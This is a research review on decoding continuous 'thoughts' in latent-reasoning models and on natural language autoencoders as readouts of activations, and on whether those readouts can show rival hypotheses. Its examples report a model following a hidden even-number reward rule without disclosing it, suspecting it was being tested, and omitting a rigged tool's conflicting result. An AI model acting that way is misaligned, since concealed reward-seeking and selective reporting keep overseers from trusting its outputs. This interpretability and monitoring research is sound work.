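Replacing the thoughts with one vector for all boards did not affect the legality of the model's moves, and the thoughts were almost the same for every board, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. If a translator produced a different account of the position from each thought, the differences would have to be made up or come from somewhere else. Sampling the model's moves could still produce plenty of variety, but it would not come from alternatives in the thoughts.

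The result covers one training run of one model, and legality is a weak test. Replacing the thoughts with random vectors barely changed the rate of legal moves, but it changed the chosen move on 18% of boards before reinforcement learning and 9% after, although some of those changes may come from numerical variation between runs. The model also played poorly throughout, matching a chess engine's first choice about 10% of the time, so it may have done little reasoning for the thoughts to encode.

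The row of zeros shows how much the choice of replacement matters, since an experimenter who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the thoughts were essential. Kshirsagar discusses a similar disagreement over Switch, a latent-reasoning model for mathematics. On problems that Switch had solved using its latent steps, replacing those steps with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, while random vectors of the right length lowered it by only 9.5 points. The developers of Switch take this as evidence that the latent steps contribute to its answers. But most answers stayed correct with random vectors, and because the test included only problems the model had already solved, any disturbance could only lower the score.

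### Testing a readout of alternatives

A readout such as "wug 0.6, zug 0.4" can therefore match the model's sampled continuations, and even the model's word list, without describing anything that the model uses. To show that the model uses what the readout describes, someone has to change the thought and predict the result. Consider a version of the puzzle in which wug leads to blicket and zug leads to gorple, and the model has to name either one. If the thought holds both branches, weakening its zug component should make gorple less likely and blicket more likely, and strengthening it should do the opposite. If the model instead picks an arrow from the prompt when it writes, neither edit should change how likely each answer is.

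The edit also needs controls. A push of the same size in a random direction should have less effect, and substituting a thought from a different puzzle should remove the preference that the readout showed. The edits must be small enough to keep the vector within its normal range, since zeros and extreme multipliers can break even a model that makes no use of a thought's content. GPT-2 Coconut on arithmetic and Cui and colleagues' repaired ProsQA model are the most promising models to test, because both lose nearly all their accuracy when noise replaces their thoughts. None of the experiments described here removes one candidate from a thought while leaving its rival in place.

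## Recovering a written chain of steps from continuous thoughts

Several methods turn continuous thoughts into an ordinary step-by-step solution instead of a list of words, but only some of their designs could report more than one solution.

### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether correct solutions appear in the thoughts of Coconut and CODI models. They used only arithmetic problems because they, too, found that the models barely need their thoughts on logic puzzles. For each thought, they took the ten highest-ranked tokens in the vocabulary projection and searched backwards from the answer. Every number used in a step has to appear at an earlier position than the step's result. The search ignores plus and times signs, which rarely appear in the thoughts.

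In Carmen's problem, the model answered 70, so the search first looks for 30 and 40. It finds "30" at the top of the second vector's list and "40" at the top of the fifth's. Since 40 is 5 × 8, it looks further back for 5 and 8, which rank second and third in the fourth vector's list. The 3 and 10 that produce 30 rank second and third in the first vector's list, which completes the gold trace.

The same lists contain 44, third below "40", and 74, third below "70". Since 30 + 44 = 74, these could be traces of a second calculation in which the model got 5 × 8 wrong. They could also be a coincidence, because numbers that look alike often rank close together. The search can't distinguish between these explanations because it looks only for solutions it already has.

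An expanded version of the dataset had one to ten valid solutions per problem, with a median of five. The search checks them all but returns only the best match, and it gives priority to the original gold trace. Returning every solution it finds would be an easy change, but shared numbers would make the result as ambiguous as Deng and colleagues' count of solutions.

With the GPT-2 Coconut model, the search found the original gold trace for 54% of correctly answered problems. This rose to 65% when any known solution counted, and to 93% when steps could also use numbers from the question that did not appear in a thought. Allowing those numbers made a much bigger difference for Coconut on Llama and for both CODI models, where the search succeeded on 65–71% of correct answers with them and 8–17% without them. The overall range of 65–93% therefore mostly shows that the thoughts contain the intermediate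 results, while the other numbers come from the question.

With ten tokens per thought, a search might find a chain by chance. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2–8% of cases, so the lists aren't broad enough to fit any chain. But this control is fairly easy to pass, because the borrowed solutions mostly use numbers unrelated to the question. A harder control would use wrong solutions built from the question's own numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80, 5 × 3 = 15, 80 + 15 = 95 for Carmen.

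The search also found correct solutions for 24–36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In one of these, Bailey has $100 after getting a $5 allowance each week for 8 weeks, and the question is how much she started with. The model answered 140, apparently because it added the $40 instead of subtracting it. The right answer, 60, ranked sixth at the answer position, so the search recovered 5 × 8 = 40, 100 − 40 = 60. That solution doesn't describe how the model reached 140. A better readout would show that the model strongly favoured 100 + 40 and gave some weight to 100 − 40.

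### Proposing steps and checking them

The backward search requires the solution in advance, so it can't be used to monitor a model on new problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, forward chaining, which assumes that the highest-ranked whole number at each thought is the result of a step. It then lists the ways to calculate that number from earlier results, numbers in the previous thoughts, and numbers in the question.

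There are usually many ways to get a thought's number from the numbers in the question. Pairs of Carmen's four numbers (10, 5, 3 and 8) can produce 14 different positive whole numbers, and combinations of three can produce at least two dozen more. For the thought that shows 30, the candidates include 10 × 3 and 5 × 8 − 10. The method chooses between them by editing the question and running the model again. If each crossword takes 11 minutes instead of 10, the first calculation gives 33 and the second gives 29, so the new top number should show which one the model uses.

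The method tries three such edits for each candidate step. On 460 problems with suitable numbers, it found a fully verified chain for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when each step needed one successful edit, 84% when each needed two and 67% when each needed all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 points lower. Across the models, it verified a chain for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. One reason may be that the check assumes the model solves the edited problem in the same way, which is less likely when it struggles with the original.

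A step can pass the loosest threshold even if the model doesn't use it. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and a thought of the Llama CODI model showed 17. The candidate 5 + 22 − 10 passed one of the three edits, because changing 22 to 23 raises the result to 18 for both this calculation and 22 − 5. It failed the other two, while 22 − 5 passed all three.

Forward chaining can't report alternatives, because it takes one number from each thought and stops at the first candidate step that passes. But the same edits could test whether lower-ranked numbers belong to an alternative calculation. If Bailey ended up with $101 instead of $100, the model's 140 should become 141. If 60 also became 61, that would be good evidence that the model was doing both calculations.

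The edits show that a thought tracks the numbers in the question, but not that the answer depends on the thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they don't claim the model uses the chains they recover, but they cite earlier experiments on a CODI model in which replacing the thoughts that held intermediate results affected its performance.

### Training each thought to encode one step

In SIM-CoT, the readable solution is part of the training target. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, were trying to fix a problem with Coconut, whose accuracy on arithmetic collapsed to 12.5% when they increased the number of thoughts to five. The thoughts had become nearly identical and had lost almost all information about which operations to perform. Their solution is a second language model, the decoder, which receives a single thought z_k and has to write the k-th step of the reference solution, s_k.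 The loss for these steps is

L_step = −Σ_k log p(s_k | z_k)

and its gradient passes through the decoder into the thought itself. Training therefore changes the thoughts to make them easier to decode, as well as teaching the decoder to read them.

Suppose the thought after dax makes the decoder give "Every dax is a wug" a probability of 0.6 and "Every dax is a zug" 0.4. If the reference solution goes through wug, the loss is 0.51. Changing the thought so that wug gets 0.99 lowers the loss to 0.01. With one reference solution per problem, any probability given to zug raises the loss, even though zug was a reasonable option at that point.

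With GPT-2, this raised Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% of a model that writes out its steps. Wei and colleagues also say that it preserves the diversity of reasoning trajectories. But they measure diversity as the distance between different thoughts, and thoughts could be very different from each other even if each encodes only one step.

The model doesn't need the decoder to produce an answer, but Wei and colleagues reuse it to display the reasoning. Like any language model, the decoder gives a probability to every possible text, so someone could sample many steps from one thought and count them to get what looks like a distributional readout. However, the decoder was never trained on a target such as "wug or zug". If its samples disagreed, the thought might hold both steps, or the decoder might just be unable to decode it reliably.

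### Decoding thoughts made from noise

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) describes FLaRe, a method that builds the translator before the reasoning model. An encoder compresses a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder learns to write the solution back out. The final version reproduces 99.1% of unseen solutions exactly. The reasoning model then learns to generate such vectors for a new question by flow matching, which starts from random noise and adjusts all eight vectors together in about 20 small steps. The model uses the question and the finished vectors to produce its answer. The vectors serve the same purpose as continuous thoughts, although the model doesn't produce them by feeding back its hidden states one at a time.

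The encoder sees one solution at a time, so each set of vectors represents one solution. Ouali and colleagues also add noise while training the encoder and decoder, so that vectors close to those for a given solution still decode to that solution. This improves accuracy, but it probably makes the decoder a poor detector of superposition. If the vectors were halfway between two solutions, the decoder would tend to write out one and give no sign of the other.

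Ouali and colleagues measure how readable the thoughts are by checking whether the decoded text contains all the intermediate results of the reference solution in order. A correct solution by another route counts as a miss. The decoded text passed this check for 46.0% of questions, and for 48.6% after a second stage of training in which the model learned from its own successful thoughts. When they read CODI's and Coconut's thoughts by taking the top token of each, the figures were 38.5% and 19.1%. Random numbers almost never passed the check.

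The Coconut model in this comparison is the Llama model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained. Their backward search recovered a solution from it for roughly two thirds of correct answers. The rate under the stricter test is 19.1% because that test covers all questions and accepts only one token and one solution, while the backward search covers only correct answers and accepts any of ten tokens and any known solution.

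### Does the answer follow the decoded steps?

A readable solution could still have nothing to do with the answer. Ouali and colleagues test this with pairs of twin problems that differ in one number. For example, Carmen might solve 6 crosswords in the twin problem instead of 3, which changes the answer from 70 to 100. The researchers save the model's thoughts from the twin problem, then substitute them for its thoughts on the original problem. If the model answers 100, it is following the substituted thoughts, and if it answers 70, it is relying on the question.

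When a model that writes out its reasoning received the twin's steps, its answer followed them in 97.2% of 824 pairs. The table shows the results for latent models, in percent. The second column includes only pairs where the model can solve both problems by itself. The last two columns include only pairs where the changed number also changes an intermediate result.

| Model | Answer follows, all pairs | Answer follows, both solvable | Readout shows twin's values | Readout shows them and answer follows |
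|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 7.3 | 19.2 | 44.7 | 6.4 |
| CODI | 31.8 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 16.1 |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7 | 91.4 | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 41.8 |

Coconut's thoughts are fairly readable, so a search can recover correct solutions from them, even though the model's answers rarely follow them. Using causal tracing, Aswal and colleagues likewise found that copying thoughts between problems barely affected the output of a Llama Coconut model. CODI has the opposite problem, because its answers often follow the twin when the readout doesn't show the twin's values.

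FLaRe does best on both counts. Its answer followed the twin about half the time when the decoded text showed the twin's values, and 12–19% of the time when it didn't. Most of the failures happened because the model had got the twin problem wrong. The second stage of training made the model more accurate but more reliant on the question, and the share of solvable pairs in which it followed the thoughts fell from 91.4% to 76.1%.

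Even so, the decoded solution and the model can reach different answers. When the second-stage model took only one refinement step instead of 20, it answered 56.7% of questions correctly, but only 36.6% of the decoded solutions reached the right answer. So for at least a fifth of the questions, the model was right and the decoded solution was wrong. The rough thought evidently contained enough information to help the model answer, but the decoder turned it into a clean solution to a different problem.

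FLaRe can produce alternatives by starting again from different noise. Before the second stage, 16 draws per question decoded to an average of 3.4 different answers. At least one was right for 77.8% of questions, compared with 61.2% for a single draw. A readout could decode all 16 and report how often each solution appears. Those frequencies would describe how the model's thoughts vary from draw to draw, but the readout would still give each set of thoughts a single story.

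### Learning from several solutions to the same problem

Kim and colleagues also use flow matching. They train on several correct solutions to each question, sampled from a model that writes out its steps. Their method has no decoder to turn the vectors back into text. Each answer starts from a new draw of noise, so by design the alternatives appear across different samples.

The training partly works against this separation. Some of the targets are blends of two solutions, as described earlier. One part of the loss also compares the words the model favours at each thought with the words in a correct solution. Since the choice of solution doesn't depend on the noise, the same set of thoughts has to match every solution in turn, and the loss is lowest when the favoured words are an average over all of them. If half the solutions went through wug and half through zug, this loss would push every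 set of thoughts to show both, whichever one the draw was supposed to represent.

Drawing new thoughts also has little measured benefit. When Kim and colleagues reused one set of thoughts for all 512 answers to a question, at least one answer was right for 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 38.5% of harder ones. With new thoughts for every answer, the figures were 54.7% and 39.8%. Most of the variety therefore remains when the thoughts are fixed, and it may come from writing out the answer, as with CODI.

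Another experiment shows that a model can at least answer correctly from a blend of solutions. Kim and colleagues took pairs of correct written solutions of the same length and averaged their token embeddings. The model's accuracy was 99.99% with the average and 100% with one solution alone, but 44.33% when the second solution came from a different question. But both solutions in a pair lead to the same answer, so the model could have followed only one, much as Soft Thinking follows its top token.

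If Coconut's or CODI's thoughts could hold several solutions, we might expect these models to benefit from seeing several during training. Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka (2026) tested this in *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning*, using 100,000 arithmetic examples with two to five solutions per question. According to Kim and colleagues, training this way helped neither method.

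Kim and colleagues got a more mixed result when they repeated the test with CODI. The share of arithmetic problems with at least one right answer among 512 barely changed, from 52.3% to 52.0%, but on harder problems it rose from 28.4% to 37.0%. The accuracy of single answers fell slightly on both. The extra solutions made CODI's answers to the harder problems more varied but did not improve its usual answer.

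This is only weak evidence against superposition. A model could hold two solutions and gain nothing from the second if one is enough to find the answer. The training method may also explain the result. According to earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues, a squared-error loss can pull a vector towards the average of several solutions, and that average may not correspond to any valid solution. Flow matching avoids this because different noise can lead to different solutions. In FLaRe, adding extra solutions to the flow model's training data raised accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0%.

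### The missing labels

All of these methods depend on written solutions, either to look for or to train on. A more flexible translator would answer any question about a thought, such as whether the model is considering zug. Such a translator, called an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Training it requires examples with known answers.

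The undated iter.ca post *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describes an attempt to build an oracle for latent reasoning, using a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. Its author couldn't see how to create training examples without already knowing what the thoughts meant, so instead trained the oracle to predict the final answer, the effect of removing a step, and the original question. The oracle's descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it replied that the model was thinking "72", the final answer. The author suspects this happened because all the training tasks involved the final answer.

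One option in the notes is to label each thought with the written step it replaced. That would train the oracle to produce a single story, for the same reason as in SIM-CoT, and the label might be wrong if the model had taken a shortcut. Another option is to search for ordinary text that leaves a model in the same hidden state as the thought. Natural language autoencoders also score a text by how well it matches the vector, which removes the need for labels.

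Blends like those of Kim and colleagues could supply some of the missing labels, because whoever makes a blend knows the two solutions in it and their proportions. A translator could train on these vectors with targets such as "solution A at 0.6 or solution B at 0.4". Its training data would at least include examples of "or", although a model that holds alternatives in its own thoughts may not store them as simple averages.

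## Translators trained to rebuild the activation from text

Natural language autoencoders don't need labels because they score each text on how well a second model can use it to rebuild the activation, or hidden state, it describes. If the activation holds two hypotheses and the text names only one, the rebuilt activation should be less accurate. This training could therefore reward a translator for giving both hypotheses as alternatives.

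### From vector to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They take an activation h from a frozen target model at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.

The verbaliser is a copy of the target model. It is prompted to describe a vector, with the activation h inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. It responds with a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z, and a learned matrix and offset turn its hidden state at the last token into ĥ, a guess at h.

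Two fresh copies of the model can't do this, because the verbaliser has never received a hidden state in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text that breaks off at a random point and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary when given the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

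FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4.

Training then switches to reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the summaries. The verbaliser writes descriptions of an activation and receives a reward based on −‖h − ĥ‖², so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. The reward doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. A penalty therefore keeps the verbaliser's writing close to what it produced after the warm start. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

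### Applying the method to continuous thoughts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their autoencoders for the activations of models that read and write ordinary text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a follow-up from November 2026, also uses activations from such a model, taken from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a natural language autoencoder for continuous thoughts.

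In the closest work, *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a translator with 1.7 billion parameters to answer questions about CODI's thoughts. It picked the GPT-2 model's final answer from four candidates 76.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a reader that received zeros instead of the thoughts. Its accuracy at judging whether a given number appeared in the reference solution was 76.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The thoughts therefore contain information that a translator can extract. But this translator's training labels came from final answers and reference solutions, which don't show whether a thought holds rival hypotheses.

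An autoencoder for Coconut or CODI would need a different warm start. The model writes no new text during its latent reasoning, so a summary of the text so far would be the same for all six of CODI's thoughts. Summaries based on the gold trace would differ between thoughts, but they would train the verbaliser to give a single story, as in SIM-CoT. GPT-2 also can't write well enough to describe its own thoughts, so the verbaliser would have to be a larger model.

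Short problems create a further risk. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote the source text, which helps the reconstructor. In training, an explanation can't quote the whole source text, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the source texts are longer. But Carmen's puzzle problem is much shorter than 500 tokens, and Coconut computes its thoughts from the question without any randomness. If a thought retained enough of the question, the verbaliser could restate the problem and a capable reconstructor could work out the thought from it, so the reconstruction would be excellent even though the text revealed nothing about the reasoning.

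### What squared error rewards

The vector after dax has wug at 0.6 and zug at 0.4. If the two names point in perpendicular directions, scaling the vector to length 1 gives a wug component of 0.83 and a zug component of 0.55. The table assumes a reconstructor that reads each text literally.

| Text | Rebuilt wug and zug components | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "wug" | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.34 |
| "wug or zug" | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.04 |
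| "wug 0.6, zug 0.4" | 0.83, 0.55 | 0.00 |

Mentioning zug removes most of the error, so the reward favours naming both candidates. Stating the weights removes only the small remainder, so training does little to teach the verbaliser to state them. Using "or" also adds no reward by itself. If the reconstructor turns "wug, then zug" into the same vector as "wug or zug", the two texts get the same reward, although the first presents alternatives as successive steps.

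A real activation holds a lot of information besides the candidates, and squared error depends on the square of each part's length. The directions that Aswal and colleagues found to matter most for a Coconut model's answer would therefore account for about 14% of the total squared length on arithmetic but less than 0.1% on ProsQA. An autoencoder that leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained could miss the ProsQA directions entirely and lose almost no reward.

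### Explanations where several outcomes are open

Ordinary text often has several plausible continuations, so existing autoencoders already give some evidence of how they describe alternatives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and read the activation at the line break. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The autoencoder's explanation lists several endings joined by "or", including "Because that's what rabbits do", "He was a hungry rabbit" and "That silly habit".

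Those three endings contain only two candidate rhymes, since two of them use "rabbit" in different wording and the third uses "habit". The explanation doesn't indicate how likely each rhyme is, and none of the endings is the line the model went on to write.

The "or" may also be a habit of style from the warm start. Claude wrote the warm-start summaries from the text alone, following instructions to note which tokens to expect next and to use words like "often" and "typically" where the model is uncertain. The verbaliser could therefore have learned to list plausible endings before any reward depended on its accuracy, and the penalty on changes in its writing would help preserve the list. Comparing line breaks that allow only one obvious rhyme with line breaks that allow several would test this. If the alternatives come from the activation, the number of different rhymes in the explanation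 should increase with the spread of the model's predictions.

A test with odd and even numbers gives a clearer case, because a number can't be both. The user asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a rule that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. The explanations from before it answered described the reward, a suspicion that this was a test, and a model considering both odd and even responses without settling on either.

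That is the paper's best example of a text that lists competing options. It still gives no weights for them, so a reader couldn't tell that the answer would almost always be even. The behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

In another case, the explanations fairly summarized the outcome but suggested a more one-sided story than a second method did. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the explanations to mean that the model had calculated 491 in advance and returned to that answer instead of the tool's result. They also built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal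 feature contributes to an output. The graph confirmed the early calculation, but it showed that both results influenced the model's answer, 491 more strongly than 492.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) asked whether explanations have a compositional structure that reflects the structure of the input, and their results on four models were largely positive. This makes it more likely that an autoencoder given a vector that blends wug and zug would produce text about both. However, a text that only joins two compatible facts with "and" can also be compositional, so the finding doesn't show that an autoencoder can recognise competing candidates.

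### Contradictions in the text

Explanations often contradict themselves, and the contradictions appear to help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this while checking whether the verbaliser's word choices contained a hidden code. They rewrote the explanations and measured the effect on the FVE. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on their ordinary meaning. Rewriting them to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims, reduced the FVE substantially, as did condensing them to two or three sentences.

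One interpretation is that the contradictions describe rival hypotheses. If an activation holds both odd and even, an explanation that mentions both will seem inconsistent, and an editor who tidies it up will delete one of them. The rewritten text would be easier to read but would describe the vector less accurately, as the calculation for wug and zug would predict.

Contradictory claims may also be several imprecise attempts to describe one thing. Suppose the verbaliser can't name the exact content of an activation but can make three guesses, whose errors are independent and equally large. If the reconstructor averages them, the expected squared error is a third of what it would be with one guess. Three incompatible guesses would then improve the reconstruction even though the activation holds a single hypothesis.

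An example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) fits this second account. The source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The source is unambiguous about the name, so these are probably not three hypotheses held by the target model. All three surnames resemble "Grizzell", and together they may identify it better than any one of them would.

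The rewriting test can't separate the two accounts, because rewriting for coherence may also remove details unrelated to the contradictions. The second account seems more likely for contradictions about facts in the source, but the first remains plausible for predictions, such as odd or even. A better test would delete only the contradictory predictions and compare the effect in passages where the target model's prediction of what follows is nearly certain with the effect in passages where it is not. Rival hypotheses should matter more in the uncertain passages, while repeated guesses at one fact could help in both.

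### Useful explanations made of false claims

Lek and colleagues measured how many of an explanation's claims the source text supports. A language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the text the target model had read. For the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models, 76.3% to 92.6% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted.

The explanations were still informative. Another judge, given only the explanation, picked the true continuation of a text from ten options 96.6–99.0% of the time. In an auditing exercise in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an investigator with access to explanations uncovered a model's hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% for investigators with other tools. Anthropic's researchers read explanations for their general themes and try to confirm what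 they find by other methods.

Better reconstruction did not make the claims more reliable. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders on three open models using Anthropic's recipe, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders. They had some reason to hope the rate would fall, because deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt it more than deleting a false claim on an unrelated subject, so training can reward false claims that are close to the truth.

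The explanations did become more specific to their source. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge a question with a different answer for each. Without an explanation, the judge did no better than chance. With the right explanation, its typical probability for the correct answer was 60–67% after the warm start and 68–82% later in training. An explanation can therefore help a reader answer a particular question even when most of its statements about the source are wrong.

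The 76–93% figure doesn't apply directly to rival hypotheses. The judge excluded predictions about future text and claims about hidden computation, since they can't be checked against the source. In the couplet, the judge would count the invented quotation "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" as unsupported but would ignore the possible endings. Nobody knows how often an alternative in an explanation is missing from the activation. The high error rate on checkable claims is still a reason to be wary of the excluded ones.

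The warm start also has a lasting influence. Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 experiment in which autoencoders with different initialisations reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but their explanations differed in plausibility. With the normal initialisation, the claims became less plausible during training. If texts that differ this much in plausibility can support similarly good reconstructions, a high FVE can't show which text is right. Two autoencoders might also reach the same FVE if one learned from summaries with several possible continuations and the other from single stories.

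### Information that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues prove that Anthropic's reward is blind to some kinds of information, even with a perfect reconstructor. Many activations could lead to the same text z. Call a random one of these H, and let u be the reconstructor's guess. Both have length 1, so

‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 H·u

Averaged over all the activations that fit the text, this becomes 2 − 2 μ·u, where μ is their mean. The best guess points in the same direction as μ, and the lowest possible loss is

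2 − 2‖μ‖

The loss therefore depends only on the length of the mean. Text that rules out some activations without changing the mean does not lower the loss.

Their example has four equally likely activations in a plane, pointing right, left, up and down. Without any text, the mean is zero and the best possible loss is 2. The text "horizontal" rules out up and down, which is one bit of information. But right and left cancel, so the mean is still zero and the loss is still 2.

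Exact cancellation is a special case. "Right or up" also rules out two of the four directions, but it lowers the loss to 0.59 because the mean of the remaining two has a length of 0.71. In a space with many dimensions, the usual case is closer to four equally likely directions that are all at right angles to each other. A text that narrows those four to two lowers the best loss from 1 to 0.59. The proof shows that a text can add useful information without raising the reward, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real activations.

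Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise. In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is at (0.55, 0.5). At the example's noise level, the best estimate from this copy alone is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44, because right and up are both plausible. If the text includes the word "horizontal", which rules out up and down, the best estimate moves to (0.91, 0) and the error falls to about 0.01, so using the word is now rewarded.

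Flow-NLA adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels because a single level wouldn't be enough. With very little noise, the activation can be recovered from the copy whatever the text contains, and with pure noise the reconstructor can again use only the mean. For the four directions, the total reward for "horizontal" is about log 2, or one bit, which matches the information in the word.

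Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on the same three models. Each table cell gives the figure for Anthropic's reward first, then the figure for Flow-NLA.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Correct continuation chosen | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% / 71.9% | 97.6% / 96.6% | 1.63 / 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% / 60.8% | 96.2% / 96.2% | 1.38 / 0.89 |
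| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% / 72.8% | 96.0% / 95.4% | 1.50 / 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful and contained fewer errors, but most of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted. The blind spot doesn't fully explain the improvement. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward responding to more information can still favour a false claim if it helps to locate the activation.

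The proof concerns the spread of activations that fit a text, not the hypotheses inside one activation, and a blend of wug and zug is still a single point. Flow-NLA could still help with blends, because it can separate two meanings of "wug or zug". "The vector contains both wug and zug" describes one point between the two directions. "The vector contains either wug or zug, but the translator can't tell which" describes two possible points. Anthropic's reconstructor outputs a single vector, and its best guess is halfway between wug and zug for both texts, so the verbaliser gets the same reward for either. Flow-NLA's reconstructor can represent one cluster for the first text and two for the second, so a verbaliser given a real blend would get a higher reward for the first text. Lek and colleagues did not test this.

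### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the whole approach, arguing that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first is that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

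The same could happen with a story about Rex. The words "Rex", "dax" and "wug" in "Rex is a dax, so a wug" may be enough to locate a vector. The word "so" adds a claim about how the model got from one to the next, which the reconstruction score doesn't test. Readers who see the right names might therefore believe the model followed a line of reasoning that never took place.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines 1,517 claims from the released Qwen autoencoder and compares how reversing a claim affects the reconstruction score with how it affects the target model. The two effects often don't match, so a claim's importance to the reconstructor is a poor guide to its importance in the model's own computation.

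The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation and used the result to change the model's behaviour. In the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two vectors, Δ. They then added it to the real activation at the line break:

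h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the model's rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

A push towards "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write that word anywhere. The odd-number test controls for this, because the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and left "odd" and "even" alone. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than a random push. This is good evidence that the activation carried information about the reward that influenced the answer.

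Šekrst and Geld accept these results but argue that they support the intervention, not the reconstruction score. The edited words lead the reconstructor to a different region of the space, and the model's behaviour then shows what that region does. A false description that led to the same region would have scored just as well. They also think the odd-number result leaves open whether the state is a belief about the reward, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since the same intervention could affect all three in the same way.

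The two positions are compatible in practice. Šekrst and Geld recommend the same procedure as a test for individual clauses. An investigator would edit one clause and pass both versions of the text through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt vector doesn't change, the score provides no support for the clause. If it does change, the investigator can use the difference to steer the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

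Researchers could use this procedure to run the missing experiment on continuous thoughts, removing one candidate and leaving the other in place. If the explanation were "wug or zug", they would delete "or zug", use the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to shift the thought, and check whether the answer that zug leads to becomes less likely. The couplet experiment replaced "rabbit" and "habit" together, so it didn't test the alternatives separately.

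## Text and scores that report several hypotheses with weights

A reader who sees "wug or zug" can't tell whether the two are about equally likely or zug is a remote possibility. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure whether a text conveys a whole distribution, including the weights. They designed it for a model's answers, so it needs some adapting before it can be applied to hidden states.

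### Measuring whether a text conveys a distribution

Suppose someone asks a model the same question many times. Let A be a batch of sampled answers, S a summary of that batch, and B one further answer. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much the batch helps to predict the further answer. Kirchhof and colleagues call a summary ideal if

I(A; B) = I(S; B)

which means that the summary predicts the next answer as well as the whole batch does.

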